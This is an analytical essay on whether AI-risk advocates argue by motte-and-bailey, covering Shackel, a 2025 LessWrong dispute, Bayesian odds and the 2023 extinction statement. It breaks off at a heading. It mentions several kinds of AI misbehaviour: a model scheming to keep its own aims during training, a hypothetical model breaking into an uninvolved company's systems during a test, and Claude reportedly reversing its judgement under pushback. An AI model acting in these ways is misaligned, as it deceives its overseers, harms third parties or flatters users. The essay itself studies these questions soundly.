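# The motte-and-bailey charge against popular AI risk messaging

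## What a motte-and-bailey charge claims and how to test one

In a motte-and-bailey argument, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one that resembles it when somebody objects, and returns to the bold claim once the objection has passed. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel took the name from a type of medieval castle and first applied it to postmodernist writers in the early 2000s. The accusation has since become common in online argument, and critics now direct it at people who warn about artificial intelligence, as one side did in a 2025 forum dispute.

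In the AI case, the modest claim is that advanced AI could pose serious risks, possibly including human extinction. The strong claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will probably cause human extinction. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Critics complain that some advocates get listeners to agree to the modest claim and then treat them as having agreed to the strong one, and often to a drastic policy as well.

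The charge is a complaint about how someone argues, so showing that the strong claim is true or false doesn't settle it. People often argue badly for true conclusions. Holding both claims at once isn't suspicious either, since anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone also thinks that AI could be dangerous. To support the charge, a critic has to show how a speaker uses the two claims, not just that the speaker believes them.

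### Shackel's castle

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, likened philosophical positions to the two parts of a motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a mound with a stone tower on it, and the bailey is the wider area of useful land around it, with a ditch on the outside. The lord wants the land, but he can hold off only a few raiders at the ditch. When many come, he retreats to the dark, damp tower until they lose patience, then returns to the land. The bailey represents the position someone wants to hold but can only lightly defend, and the motte represents the secure, dull position he would hardly bother to hold for its own sake.

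Shackel has used the example "morality is socially constructed". It sounds like the claim that nothing is really right or wrong, only approved or disapproved of in one society or another. When challenged, the speaker explains that by "morality" he means people's beliefs about right and wrong. Those beliefs certainly have social origins, since people pick up most of them through language and from one another. But nobody had disputed this, and it leaves open whether slavery was wrong in the societies that approved of it. If the speaker later dismisses all moral criticism of other cultures as a confusion, he has returned to the first claim, which is the bailey.

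Shackel calls a sentence of this kind a Troll's Truism. It has two readings, one exciting but false and the other true but trivial, and the false reading seems credible because the other is true. Some writers create the ambiguity themselves by redefining a word. The French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", and also that one should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces "truth" with that definition throughout Foucault's passage, only ordinary remarks about institutions remain.

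Shackel thought the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, since anyone who accepts it can see that the doctrine survived only by "systematic vacillation" between the two positions. That goes too far if it means that any doctrine combining secure claims with speculative ones must fail, because honest enquiry combines them too. A cosmologist may be sure that the universe is expanding but only hopeful about her explanation of why. Someone who gives up a bold claim and keeps the modest one has corrected himself, and he can fairly return to the bold claim with the better argument his opponent asked for. The fault is switching back and forth between the positions, which happens between people and over time, so a critic cannot identify it from a list of somebody's beliefs.

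### A doctrine is not a fallacy

By 2014 bloggers had spread the term widely, and many called a motte-and-bailey doctrine a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Shackel replied that, strictly, it is neither. A fallacy is an invalid argument, and equivocation is a shift in the meaning of a word that ought to keep one meaning. A doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument, so it cannot be a fallacy.

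A motte-and-bailey doctrine gives an arguer opportunities to commit fallacies. The basic one, in Shackel's shorthand, is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which the arguer presents reasons for the modest claim as if they were reasons for the bold one. "AI could be dangerous, therefore it will probably kill everyone" has this form. Hardly anyone would state it so baldly, but the step is easier to miss when ten pages separate the two claims, or when a speaker makes one to a journalist and the other to supporters.

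The distinction between a motte-and-bailey fallacy and a motte-and-bailey doctrine matters when two people are speaking. Suppose one activist makes the bold claim and another defends the modest one. Their friends may say that neither has done anything wrong, since neither has switched claims. Shackel accepts this defence against an accusation of fallacy, because a fallacy needs a single argument and the separate remarks of different people do not add up to one. But he rejects it against the accusation that both hold a motte-and-bailey doctrine, because people who declare their adherence to a doctrine are open to criticism for the whole of it. Some believers do press the bold part while others shield them from criticism by defending the modest part.

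His answer is fair when someone has openly endorsed a position that includes both claims. If a campaign group claims in its platform that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and its spokesman answers every question about that claim by saying that AI carries risks, a critic may treat both claims as the group's. The same goes for a person who says she accepts a particular author's argument and then defends only its mildest premise. The answer is unfair when two people merely share a worry, because thinking that AI is dangerous does not commit someone to every prediction that other worried people have made. Likewise, people who sign a public statement commit themselves only to that statement, not to what other signatories say in interviews.

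### The weak man

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander did most to popularise the term. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Alexander (2014) describes a cycle in which someone makes a controversial statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, claims to have meant that all along, and returns to the controversial statement once the argument is over. His examples include religion, feminism and quack medicine. He also includes the rationalist community, a loose online movement around improving human reasoning to which he belongs. Its critics say that it defines rationality as whatever helps people achieve their goals, then promotes Bayesian statistics and utilitarianism under that name.

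One of Alexander's examples concerns AI. He writes that "singularitarians" predict a singularity with certainty because, they say, the word only means a time when technology has become too different to imagine. Few people would deny that technology will get strange. But everywhere else, he says, they use the word for an intelligence explosion, a much more specific scenario that needs much more evidence. Chalmers describes that scenario as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

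The example shows the form of the manoeuvre clearly, but it is incomplete as an accusation because Alexander names no one who used the word both ways. Some writers had taken care not to. In a September 2007 blog post (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated singularity talk into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and distinguished their core claims from their strong ones. The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change speeds up because it produces further change. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which would make it predictable. With the two claims listed separately, a reader can accept the core claim, reject the strong one, and know which is under discussion.

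Alexander's essay also warns people who enjoy making the charge. He credits a friend, probably the writer Robby Bensinger, with the point that the motte-and-bailey is the mirror image of another bad habit, attacking a weak man. A straw man is an argument that nobody holds. A weak man, as Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) explains, is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people do hold, and that an opponent brings up because it is easy to beat. His example is an atheist who refutes religion by refuting the Westboro Baptist Church, a group notorious for picketing funerals. Both habits involve a substitution, since the defender in a motte-and-bailey swaps a hard position for one that is easier to defend, and the attacker of a weak man swaps in the easiest target.

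So both sides of an exchange can accuse each other. The critic of AI warnings says that the advocate has retreated from "it will kill us" to "it could be dangerous", and the advocate says that she never claimed it would kill us and that the critic is answering somebody else. Alexander thinks such a quarrel means the discussion went wrong several steps earlier, when the parties agreed to argue about a loose set of associated ideas. If they had chosen a specific proposition, either of them could see at once when the other changed the subject.

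Philosophers who study argument had come to the idea of the weak man in a different way. According to *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin suggested in 2006 that one can misrepresent a whole debate by selecting a weak opponent. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and John Casey (2014) break the weak man into three steps: the critic picks the weakest of the other side's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws a larger conclusion about the other side. They do not object to the first two steps, because refuting a bad argument is useful, particularly if many people believe it. They object to the third, when the critic uses that one refutation to close the discussion or to suggest that his opponents are not worth hearing. A critic may therefore attack the strong claim about AI as hard as he likes, even if few people hold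 it, but he is wrong to count its defeat against people who do not hold it.

Aikin and Casey add an opposite error, the iron man, in which a third party improves a speaker's claim and then presents the improved version as what the speaker had said. In their example, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that Reagan's cuts had outweighed his increases. This was a different and much more defensible claim, and it made the interviewer look ignorant even though she had her facts right. Two people can also produce a motte-and-bailey this way. If someone says that AI will kill everyone and a sympathiser explains that he only meant there are risks, the critic who took the words at face value looks foolish.

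### Harris's objection

Making the charge can itself be a way of dodging an argument. Randy Allen Harris, a professor of rhetoric, raised this objection in *Commentary on Shackel* (2003), a reply to a conference paper Shackel gave before the 2005 article appeared. Harris said that Shackel accuses postmodernists of hiding in their mottes but is himself "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight", because he keeps retreating to a "siege engine". Jamal (2023), in *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, a forum discussion that quotes the passage, takes the point to be about charity. While a speaker using a motte-and-bailey replaces his own bold claim with a safe one, an uncharitable critic replaces the speaker's safe claim with a bold one and then complains when the speaker will not defend it.

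The published article gives Harris some support. Shackel introduces his names for postmodernist manoeuvres as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal", and he admits that he does not have space to defend the general diagnosis of postmodernism. With Foucault, though, he argues against the bold claim itself. He considers the possibility that Foucault was offering a real theory on which a belief is true if society has manufactured it in the right way, and he argues that the theory is absurd. Ptolemy's society manufactured the belief that the sun goes round the earth, so the theory implies that the belief was true and that the sun did go round the earth. Even if this misreads Foucault, the argument against the theory does not depend on the idea of a motte and bailey.

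Harris's objection shows that a critic who proves that an advocate switches between two claims about AI must still answer anyone who defends the strong claim directly. But the charge can have merit, because the critic has a legitimate complaint about the advocate.

*Mottes, Baileys, Strawmen, and Cherry Groves*, a 2021 blog post, describes the same difficulty from the side of the accused. Its author had declined to defend an extreme view that an opponent attributed to critical race theory, and the opponent called this a retreat to the motte. The author replied that the movement's scholars had never held that view. The post suggests that "one man's bailey" may be "another man's strawman". Finding a few people who do hold the extreme view proves little, because any large body of opinion contains some. The post calls this supply of easy quotations a cherry grove.

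Public argument about AI gives critics a great many statements to cherry-pick. John Murawski (2020), reporting on the term's spread into politics for RealClearInvestigations, describes slogans of left and right that work as mottes, among them "black lives matter" and "make America great again". Few people will oppose the plain words, but each slogan also names a political programme that many people oppose. He quotes the philosopher Andrew Aberdein on why the charge has become easier to prove. Most informal talk once went unrecorded, whereas social media posts stay online, where a critic can search them for both halves of the manoeuvre. This gives critics more evidence, but it also lets them take the bold half from one stranger's posts and the modest half from another's.

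### Four conditions

Put together, these arguments yield a test with four parts. A charge of motte-and-bailey holds when the record shows all of them:

1. Both claims appear in the words of one speaker, or of people who have declared their adherence to one position.
2. The speaker advances the strong claim when nobody is challenging it.
3. Under challenge, the speaker offers the modest claim as a defence of the strong one.
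4. The speaker then resumes the strong claim, or credits it with the modest claim's support.

The motte and the bailey must come from the same speaker or position, which rules out the weak man and the cherry grove. The bailey must also be something the speaker asserts when no one is challenging it, so a claim supplied by a critic doesn't count. If an advocate says something only after an interviewer has pushed for the worst case, it is poor evidence of what she was trying to persuade people of.

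The main difficulty is determining whether an advocate is using the modest claim to defend the strong one. An advocate can say "AI could be dangerous" to open a talk, find common ground or explain why a subject deserves funding, and none of these is a retreat. It is a retreat when someone asks why they should believe the strong claim and the advocate gives the modest one as an answer meant to settle the question. The record will not always show this, and where it does not, the charge is unproved.

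Returning to the strong claim distinguishes a motte-and-bailey manoeuvre from a concession. Murawski notes that people usually start from the motte and only sometimes lead with the bailey, so a speaker may first win agreement to the modest claim and then treat that agreement as support for the strong one. The fourth condition therefore covers credit as well as resumption. A speaker who gives a proper argument for the strong claim before resuming it has not misused the agreement.

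The modest claim lends the strong one some support. If the strong claim implies the modest one, learning that the modest one is true rules out some of the ways the strong one could have been false. Suppose a listener gives the strong claim a probability of 10 percent and the modest claim 80 percent, and then becomes certain of the modest one. Her probability for the strong claim should rise to 12.5 percent (0.10 divided by 0.80). Someone arguing by motte-and-bailey wrongly acts as if it should rise most of the way to certainty.

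None of the conditions requires insincerity. A speaker can switch between two claims because he hasn't noticed that they differ, and still mislead the listener.

### Where AI arguments can slip

Moving from the modest claim to the strong one requires several steps, and a speaker may take any of them without saying so. Each step is legitimate if the speaker gives an argument for it.

One way to slide from a weak claim to a strong one is to move from possible to probable. "AI could cause extinction" is true whether the chance is one in a thousand or nine in ten, but "AI will probably cause extinction" needs a chance in the upper part of that range. The strong claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence, and people drop that condition. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 90 percent likely if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, and that there is an even chance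 anyone will. She is committed to a 45 percent chance of extinction by that route, so "We will probably all die" overstates her view.

**From serious harm to extinction.** An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's future, such as disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. The term therefore covers some outcomes in which nobody dies, but it ordinarily excludes many serious harms, such as mass unemployment or a crippling cyberattack. P(doom), the informal term for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, is similarly loose, because some people count only extinction and others include disempowerment. A researcher who puts extinction at 5 percent and disempowerment without extinction at another 15 percent could truthfully report a P(doom) of either 5 or 20 percent, but an audience that took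 20 percent as the chance of extinction would be misled.

One distinction to check is between AI acting on its own and people misusing AI. The strong claim, as its defenders usually mean it, is about a system that pursues aims nobody gave it. Evidence that a criminal could use a chatbot to plan an attack supports the modest claim that AI is dangerous, but it shows little about whether an AI system would turn on its makers. The two dangers can also call for different remedies, since keeping a model away from criminals does not stop it from pursuing aims of its own.

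Agreeing that AI is dangerous does not settle which policy to adopt. Someone who agrees may favour safety testing, liability law, more research or a complete ban. An advocate of the ban needs further premises about how large the danger is, whether the ban would work and what its drawbacks would be. Likewise, an opponent who criticises the ban has not yet argued against the concern.

### Two conversations

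Suppose Ruth is campaigning against a new data centre. She tells a town meeting that superintelligence will kill everyone in the room if companies build it the way they build AI now, so the council must refuse planning permission. Daniel asks why extinction is likely and not just possible. "So you think it's perfectly safe?" says Ruth. "Plenty of people who build these systems say they could be dangerous." Daniel agrees that they could be. "Good," says Ruth. "Then you agree that it will kill us, and you can vote with me."

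The charge holds here because Ruth made both claims herself, and she made the strong one before anybody had pressed her. When Daniel asked why he should think extinction likely, she gave him a reason to think only that danger was possible. Once he granted that, she treated him as having also granted that extinction was likely. She also slid from serious harm to extinction, and from concern to a planning decision in one town, which might not stop a company from building elsewhere.

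Suppose the meeting begins the same way and Daniel asks the same question, but Ruth answers differently. "You'd probably agree that it could be dangerous," she says. "I'm also claiming that it would probably kill us, and that needs its own argument. Mine is that nobody knows how to choose the aims of a system like that, and that with almost any other aims it would end up taking what we need to live. If you don't accept that, you shouldn't accept my conclusion." Daniel says he doesn't accept the second step. Ruth says that they disagree, and the following week she makes the same argument in the next town.

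The charge fails because Ruth never used the modest claim to defend the strong one, although she has voiced both and has gone back to the strong one. Her argument may still be poor, and she has yet to explain what refusing a planning application would achieve. Daniel can say so, and the obvious step for him to challenge is the one about taking what people need to live.

Daniel is open to the same charge. Suppose he writes in the local paper that extinction from AI is science fiction and that no government needs to prepare for it. When a reader asks how he knows, he answers that he is only pointing out that nobody has proved AI will kill us. That is true, but the risk could still be large enough to plan for. If his next column calls the whole subject science fiction again, with no new argument, he has done what Ruth did at the first meeting.

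## From possible doom to probable doom: a 2025 forum dispute

In May 2025, a critic of AI doom arguments made the charge plainly on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, during an argument under a post about a Victorian novelist. He accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous, but he disagreed with people who think it will probably destroy humanity, a claim he said needs far more evidence.

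### Eliot's machines

*AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) reproduces a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Gross was surprised by how well the chapter anticipated modern "doomerism", an informal and often unfriendly name for the belief that AI is heading for catastrophe. The literary scholar Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the book Eliot's "last and strangest work" and the chapter "a very peculiar piece of writing" even by the book's standards.

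The chapter is a comic dialogue. Theophrastus, the narrator, has seen a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones. He has also heard of "a machine for drawing the right conclusion", which he expects someone to improve until it can find true premises as well. His friend Trost, who looks forward to automation, tells him not to worry, because machines are our slaves and need human skill to build them, feed them and read their results. "When we cease, they cease," Trost says. Theophrastus replies that machines might one day feed, repair and reproduce themselves. People would by then have grown feeble for lack of work, and natural selection would wipe them out. The machines would feel no malice, because they would not be conscious.

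The doom that Gross found in 1879 is a conditional speculation. Theophrastus asks how anyone knows that machines will not come to reproduce themselves, and he says that human extinction must follow if they do, but he never estimates how likely they are to do so. At the end, when Trost demands to know whose premises these are, Theophrastus answers that "nobody really holds them".

### The critic's dilemma

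The critic saw a tension between the claim that people could foresee AI doom in the 19th century and the claim that modern arguments for it rest on a technical understanding of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. If the core worry predates the technology by a century, he wrote, it can't depend on technical details "in any deep or meaningful way". He suggested that it might instead rest on a philosophical attitude that artificial life is bad by default and biological life is good. In that case, he thought, the arguments look more like gut reactions to the idea of a mechanical mind.

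Someone replied that the basic worry is simple and that nobody pretends otherwise. The critic agreed, as far as the modest claim went. He was talking about people who call doom probable, and he explained that by belief in doom he meant the belief that it is more likely than not. Pieced together from several comments, his argument is this:

1. The claim that advanced AI could be dangerous needs little evidence. One could say as much of aliens or of large-scale human cloning.
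2. The claim that AI will probably destroy humanity needs a great deal more.
3. Many people who make the second claim say that technical arguments support it.
4. If the main reasons for the second claim were already available in the 19th century, those technical arguments are not what convinces people.
5. In that case, debates about the technical arguments miss the real disagreement.

The critic's example of a technical argument was the counting argument for scheming. A scheming model behaves well during training so that it can keep its own aims and act on them later. According to the counting argument, far more sets of aims would lead a model to scheme than would make it honestly want what its developers want, so training is likely to produce a schemer. He argued that if a believer would still expect doom after this argument failed, there is little use in the two sides spending months on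 it.

The first two steps are right, and most of the people who replied to him did not dispute them. The problem is the condition in the fourth step. The critic needs to show that a writer in 1879 had the reasons that now lead people to think the conclusion probable, but Eliot's chapter shows only that a writer then could imagine it. Theophrastus's reasons are that idle humans will degenerate and that machines will outcompete them. He offers nothing like the counting argument, and he does not describe machines whose aims someone tried and failed to choose.

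### The replies

The first respondent in *AI Doomerism in 1879* compared the critic's reasoning to arguing that the Wright brothers had no technical grounds for expecting their aeroplane to fly because Leonardo da Vinci had believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. This is a good answer to the claim that an old conclusion must rest on old reasons. It leaves open whether today's believers in AI doom have evidence comparable to the Wrights' wind tunnel tests or only something like Leonardo's drawings.

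The same respondent then explained that people use technical knowledge to adjust a prior, the probability they give to something before looking at a particular body of evidence. The respondent thought the idea that something smarter than humans might displace us deserves a prior that isn't tiny, and guessed that most reasonable sceptics start at 5 percent or more, then move down because they expect companies to test their products or think someone could always switch a dangerous system off. Looking at real AI systems had made the respondent somewhat less worried overall. The critic answered that he was making no claim about priors and wanted to know what drives the high estimates.

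The respondent then made an argument that was harder to answer. People in the 19th century could also have said that machines would never be dangerous, because God would protect us or because tools always obey their owners. Some people now have sophisticated technical reasons for thinking AI will be safe. If an old intuition behind a belief discredits the modern reasons for it, then these technical reasons are discredited too. The respondent made up the Victorian reassurances, but Trost gives a real one in Eliot's chapter. He is sure that machines will stay our slaves and stop when we stop. The chapter includes early versions of both the optimists' and the pessimists' views, so it can't count against only one side.

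In reply, the critic restated his position more cautiously. If the core arguments were available in the 19th century, he said, the deciding factor for most believers is "probably something relatively abstract or philosophical", though technical arguments might still be relevant. The respondent now saw that part of the confusion was about numbers. In the respondent's view, conceptual arguments that a Victorian could have followed might justify a probability of doom above 5 percent, but they could not reasonably justify one above 50 percent, and "definitely not" one above 90. Details of machine learning could move a person's estimate above or below 50 percent. The respondent's own estimate was below 50 percent, but the respondent was still very concerned.

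This concedes most of what the critic had said about possible and probable doom. The two still disagreed about whether technical facts had in practice raised people's estimates of doom above 50 percent, and neither had evidence beyond their impressions of other forum users.

A second commenter argued instead that technical facts hardly matter. This commenter found the simple argument that "building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous" compelling by itself, and thought details of current systems reveal about as much about whether a superintelligence would care about us as beetle neurons reveal about whether a government would. This comment led the critic to say there was a motte-and-bailey here "worth unpacking". The modest claim is that building such minds seems dangerous, and he had never disputed it.

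Apparently the same person replied to him with an analogy about a flood. Someone who hears that a flood is coming does not much care whether the messenger understands hydrodynamics, but does care whether he knows where the water is coming from and how the land lies. That is a fair point against the view that only technical evidence can justify confidence, and the critic had invited it by talking about "technical" arguments. But the direction of the water and the shape of the valley are still evidence, and without them the messenger would only be reminding people that floods happen. The commenter said that many further arguments justify more confident concern about AI but did not set any of them out.

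Another commenter thought the danger was common sense, citing the line in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that drinking from a bottle marked poison is certain to disagree with you. The commenter argued that you don't need to know how the poison works, just as you don't need Newtonian mechanics to know that hitting yourself with a brick will hurt, and that if the theory predicted otherwise, you would doubt the theory. The commenter also complained that the critic demanded rigour from only one side, because no technical understanding of deep learning predicts that AI companies' final products will be safe.

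That complaint would be reasonable against someone who asserts that AI will be safe, but the critic had not asserted that. The analogies are less fair. Poison and bricks are known to do harm reliably, so accepting the comparison means accepting that harm from AI is near certain, while the comment set out to show only that worry is sensible. AI has no such track record, and the two sides disagree about how dangerous it is. The critic replied that the comment had helped him. If the belief rests on common sense, people should argue about that common sense rather than about deep learning.

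### The book announcement

One commenter denied that the main doom arguments are meant to be about deep learning, describing them as theories of agency and goals, many of them older than the current methods. The critic replied by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had just announced a book. According to the announcement, if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

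He drew two conclusions from the sentence announcing the book. The first was that prominent people really do make the strong claim, since the sentence has no "might" or "we think". He was plainly right about this, and the announcement is not the only example. MIRI's *The Problem* reports its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". The second, which he inferred from the words about current techniques, was that deep learning is the main reason for the authors' high estimate. This conclusion is weaker because a sentence written to announce a book need not record how its authors formed their opinion, as another commenter pointed out with some heat.

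The critic's opponents said that Yudkowsky had been making these arguments long before deep learning. The critic replied that Yudkowsky had long warned of a significant risk but, as far as the critic knew, had begun to argue for a high probability only around the time deep learning emerged. One opponent pointed out that on Arbital, an explanatory website that holds much of the older material, a search for "deep learning" returned two results and a search for "utility function" returned five pages. These results are some evidence of what the old arguments were about, but they don't show when anyone came to think doom was probable. Nobody in the thread quoted an early estimate from Yudkowsky that could have settled the point.

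The same opponent had a better argument, which distinguished the overall probability of doom from the probability of doom if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives soon. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Someone might have concluded years ago, by abstract reasoning, that the second probability was high. When deep learning then made an early arrival look likely, her overall probability of doom went up, though she had learned nothing new about why AI is dangerous. The critic objected that an early arrival isn't alarming in itself, because anyone could have expected AGI eventually and the passing of time is no reason to grow more pessimistic. If short timelines do raise the estimate, he said, it must be because deep learning seems riskier than a slower route.

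Which of them is right depends on how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived late. Someone who is sure that AGI will come eventually, and who thinks doom is 90 percent likely whenever it does, should stay at 90 percent after progress in deep learning, as the critic says. But someone equally sure that AGI will come might put doom at 90 percent if it comes soon and 10 percent if it comes late, because there would be more time to prepare. If benchmark results raise her probability of an early arrival from 5 to 90 percent, her overall probability of doom rises from 14 to 82 percent. She may think this only because an early arrival leaves too little time, even if she considers deep learning no more dangerous than other methods.

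MIRI separates the two questions this way. It forecasts catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, and it says recent progress in machine learning has put that within reach.

According to another participant, Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will go well for humans only if someone first works out in detail how to express human values in a form that a machine can optimise. Deep learning matters to their argument because it looks set to deliver superhuman ability without that theory. The first premise is abstract and could have been written at almost any time, but the argument also needs the second, which is about current technology. The critic's choice between old intuitions and technical facts is therefore a false one. This account also rebuts his suggestion that the worry is a prejudice in favour of biology, since intelligent aliens that had evolved separately would be dangerous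 for much the same reason.

By then the critic and one of his opponents were each complaining that the other had misunderstood him. A bystander asked o3, an OpenAI model, to judge the dispute, and its answer favored the critic. The opponent got the same verdict from Anthropic's Claude but reported that its answer changed as soon as he pushed back. The critic eventually said that people were talking past each other and dropped the discussion.

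### From 5 to 95 percent

While defending his reading of the announcement, the critic gave an illustration with numbers. Suppose abstract reasoning available in the 19th century gets someone to a 5 percent chance that AI poses an existential risk, and that watching deep learning develop then takes her to 95 percent. It would be fair to say that deep learning is the main source of her concern. If she had been at 95 percent before deep learning existed, it would not be. (Taken literally, a chance that AI "poses a risk" is a chance that the modest claim is true. He clearly meant the chance of doom itself, but the slip shows how easily the two run together.)

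The illustration gives a way to measure the gap between possible and probable. It is easiest to work in odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if doom is coming than if it is not. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1. Moving from the first to the second requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. Even evidence certain to appear if doom is coming would need to have less than a 0.3 percent chance of appearing otherwise.

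Going from 5 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 19, and going from 50 to 95 percent multiplies them by 19 again. Someone who has argued from 5 percent to an even chance therefore needs equally strong evidence again to reach 95 percent. Small pieces of evidence can add up, but slowly. If each observation is twice as likely if doom is coming than if it isn't, it takes nine of them to raise the odds by the full factor of 361. Those observations must also be independent, and nine models that misbehave because nine companies train them in the same way don't meet that condition.

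The arithmetic supports the critic's main point. An argument that makes doom worth worrying about may be hundreds of times too weak to make it nearly certain. But the calculation also shows that he can't set priors aside as he wanted to. A person who starts at 50 percent needs a factor of 19 to reach 95 percent, while a person who starts at 1 percent needs a factor of 1,881, so they can agree about every fact of machine learning and still end up far apart. The factor doesn't have to come from technical evidence either, since a good abstract argument that a person hadn't considered could also change what they ought to believe.

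### What one incident can show

The same method works for evidence about how AI systems behave. Suppose a model breaks into the systems of an uninvolved company during a cybersecurity test.

This would be good evidence for the modest claim, and relevant because nobody had asked the model to harm a stranger. How far this invented incident would support the strong claim depends on what else could have caused it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks that if superintelligence is built, there is a 25 percent chance that AI is harmless, a 70 percent chance that it does serious harm that humanity survives, and a 5 percent chance that it causes extinction. Suppose she also thinks such an incident had a 1 percent chance of happening if AI is harmless, a 60 percent chance if it is harmful but survivable, and a 90 percent chance if it causes extinction.

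| Outcome | Before the incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless | 25% | 0.5% |
| Serious harm, humanity survives | 70% | 90% |
| Extinction | 5% | 10% |

She should now be almost sure that AI can do serious harm, and her probability of extinction has roughly doubled, to about 10%. The incident is therefore relevant to extinction, despite what a sceptic might tell her, but it doesn't prove the case, as an advocate might claim.

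The result depends mostly on the 60 percent. If she thought an incident like this had only a 5 percent chance of happening in a survivable future, her probability of extinction would rise to about 55 percent. An advocate who wants to use the incident to support the strong claim should therefore argue that such reckless behaviour would be surprising unless something had gone very badly wrong. That is hard to argue because there is a much more ordinary explanation. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model trained this way may cut corners in ways that harm other people, whether or not its successors could ever kill anyone.

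### Whether anyone switched claims

The critic called what he saw a motte-and-bailey, so the four-part test applies to what each person in the thread wrote.

The first respondent never asserted the strong claim and put the chance of doom at no more than 50 percent. The commenter who brought up the flood came closer to asserting it, by giving a simple argument about danger more weight than any technical fact about "our likelihood of survival". But the commenter gave no probability, and someone can believe there are grounds for more confident concern without believing that extinction is likely. The commenter who brought up the poison bottle defended the modest claim with analogies that suit the strong one. That shift is open to objection, but a single comment that never returns to the strong claim is not a motte-and-bailey. Yudkowsky and Soares did assert the strong claim, but they took no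 part in the thread, and the announcement contains no retreat to the modest claim.

So nobody in the thread both made the strong claim and retreated to the weaker one. The critic took the bailey from a book announcement and the motte from forum users, most of whom had not endorsed the book. The first respondent had noticed this problem early and asked him for specific people or public statements. The statement he eventually produced showed that the strong claim had been made, but not that the people making it also retreat to the weaker one.

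His own posts are open to the same charge. He began by claiming that doom arguments can't rest on technical details in any meaningful way. When challenged, he said that his "actual position" was a conditional one about what probably matters most to most believers. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote of people "pretending" that the real disagreement is about deep learning, which sounds more like his opening claim. This is about as close to a motte-and-bailey as anything his opponents wrote. But he was arguing with several people at once, and he may simply have overstated his point and then corrected it, so the charge against him is unproved too.

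His comment therefore fails as an accusation, but it was useful as a request that people say which claim they are defending, and it got at least one of them to give numbers. The difficulty of finding someone to hold to account came up again that November, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with people who say their work will destroy the world but could find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". If they are right, sharing a worry doesn't mean that the forum users hold the same position as the book.

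## The 2023 extinction statement and its critics in Montreal

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the nearest thing to a shared text on the subject. It says that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their early work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

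### What the signatories agreed to

Signing the statement meant accepting that AI creates some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability or date, proposes no policy, and leaves open whether an AI system would act on its own or people would misuse one. People could sign it whether they thought the chance of extinction was one in a hundred or nearly certain. One reader of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, thought it fell "just short of actually acknowledging nontrivial probability" of extinction. The reader is right about the wording, although few people would ask for a worldwide effort against a risk they thought trivial.

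The Center kept the sentence vague on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought company heads liked the lack of detail because it advertised the power of their technology without limiting their options. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised an open letter that spring calling for a pause in AI development, then signed this one, which did not call for one. Meyer can't show why Altman signed, but he is right that signing committed the companies to nothing.

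The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the sentence it publicized. Its headline announced a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and its text credited the signatories with "establishing" this risk as one of the world's most important problems. But the signatories had compared priorities, not the sizes of the two risks, and their signatures establish only that they were willing to sign the statement. This is exaggeration but not yet a motte-and-bailey, since even the headline falls well short of claiming that extinction is likely.

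At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, rejected even the modest claim that AI poses a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement's release, he wrote that he had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that the headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Nobody knows how many others signed with as little attention to the wording, but his case shows that a signature is imperfect evidence of what someone believes.

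### From 2 percent to over 90

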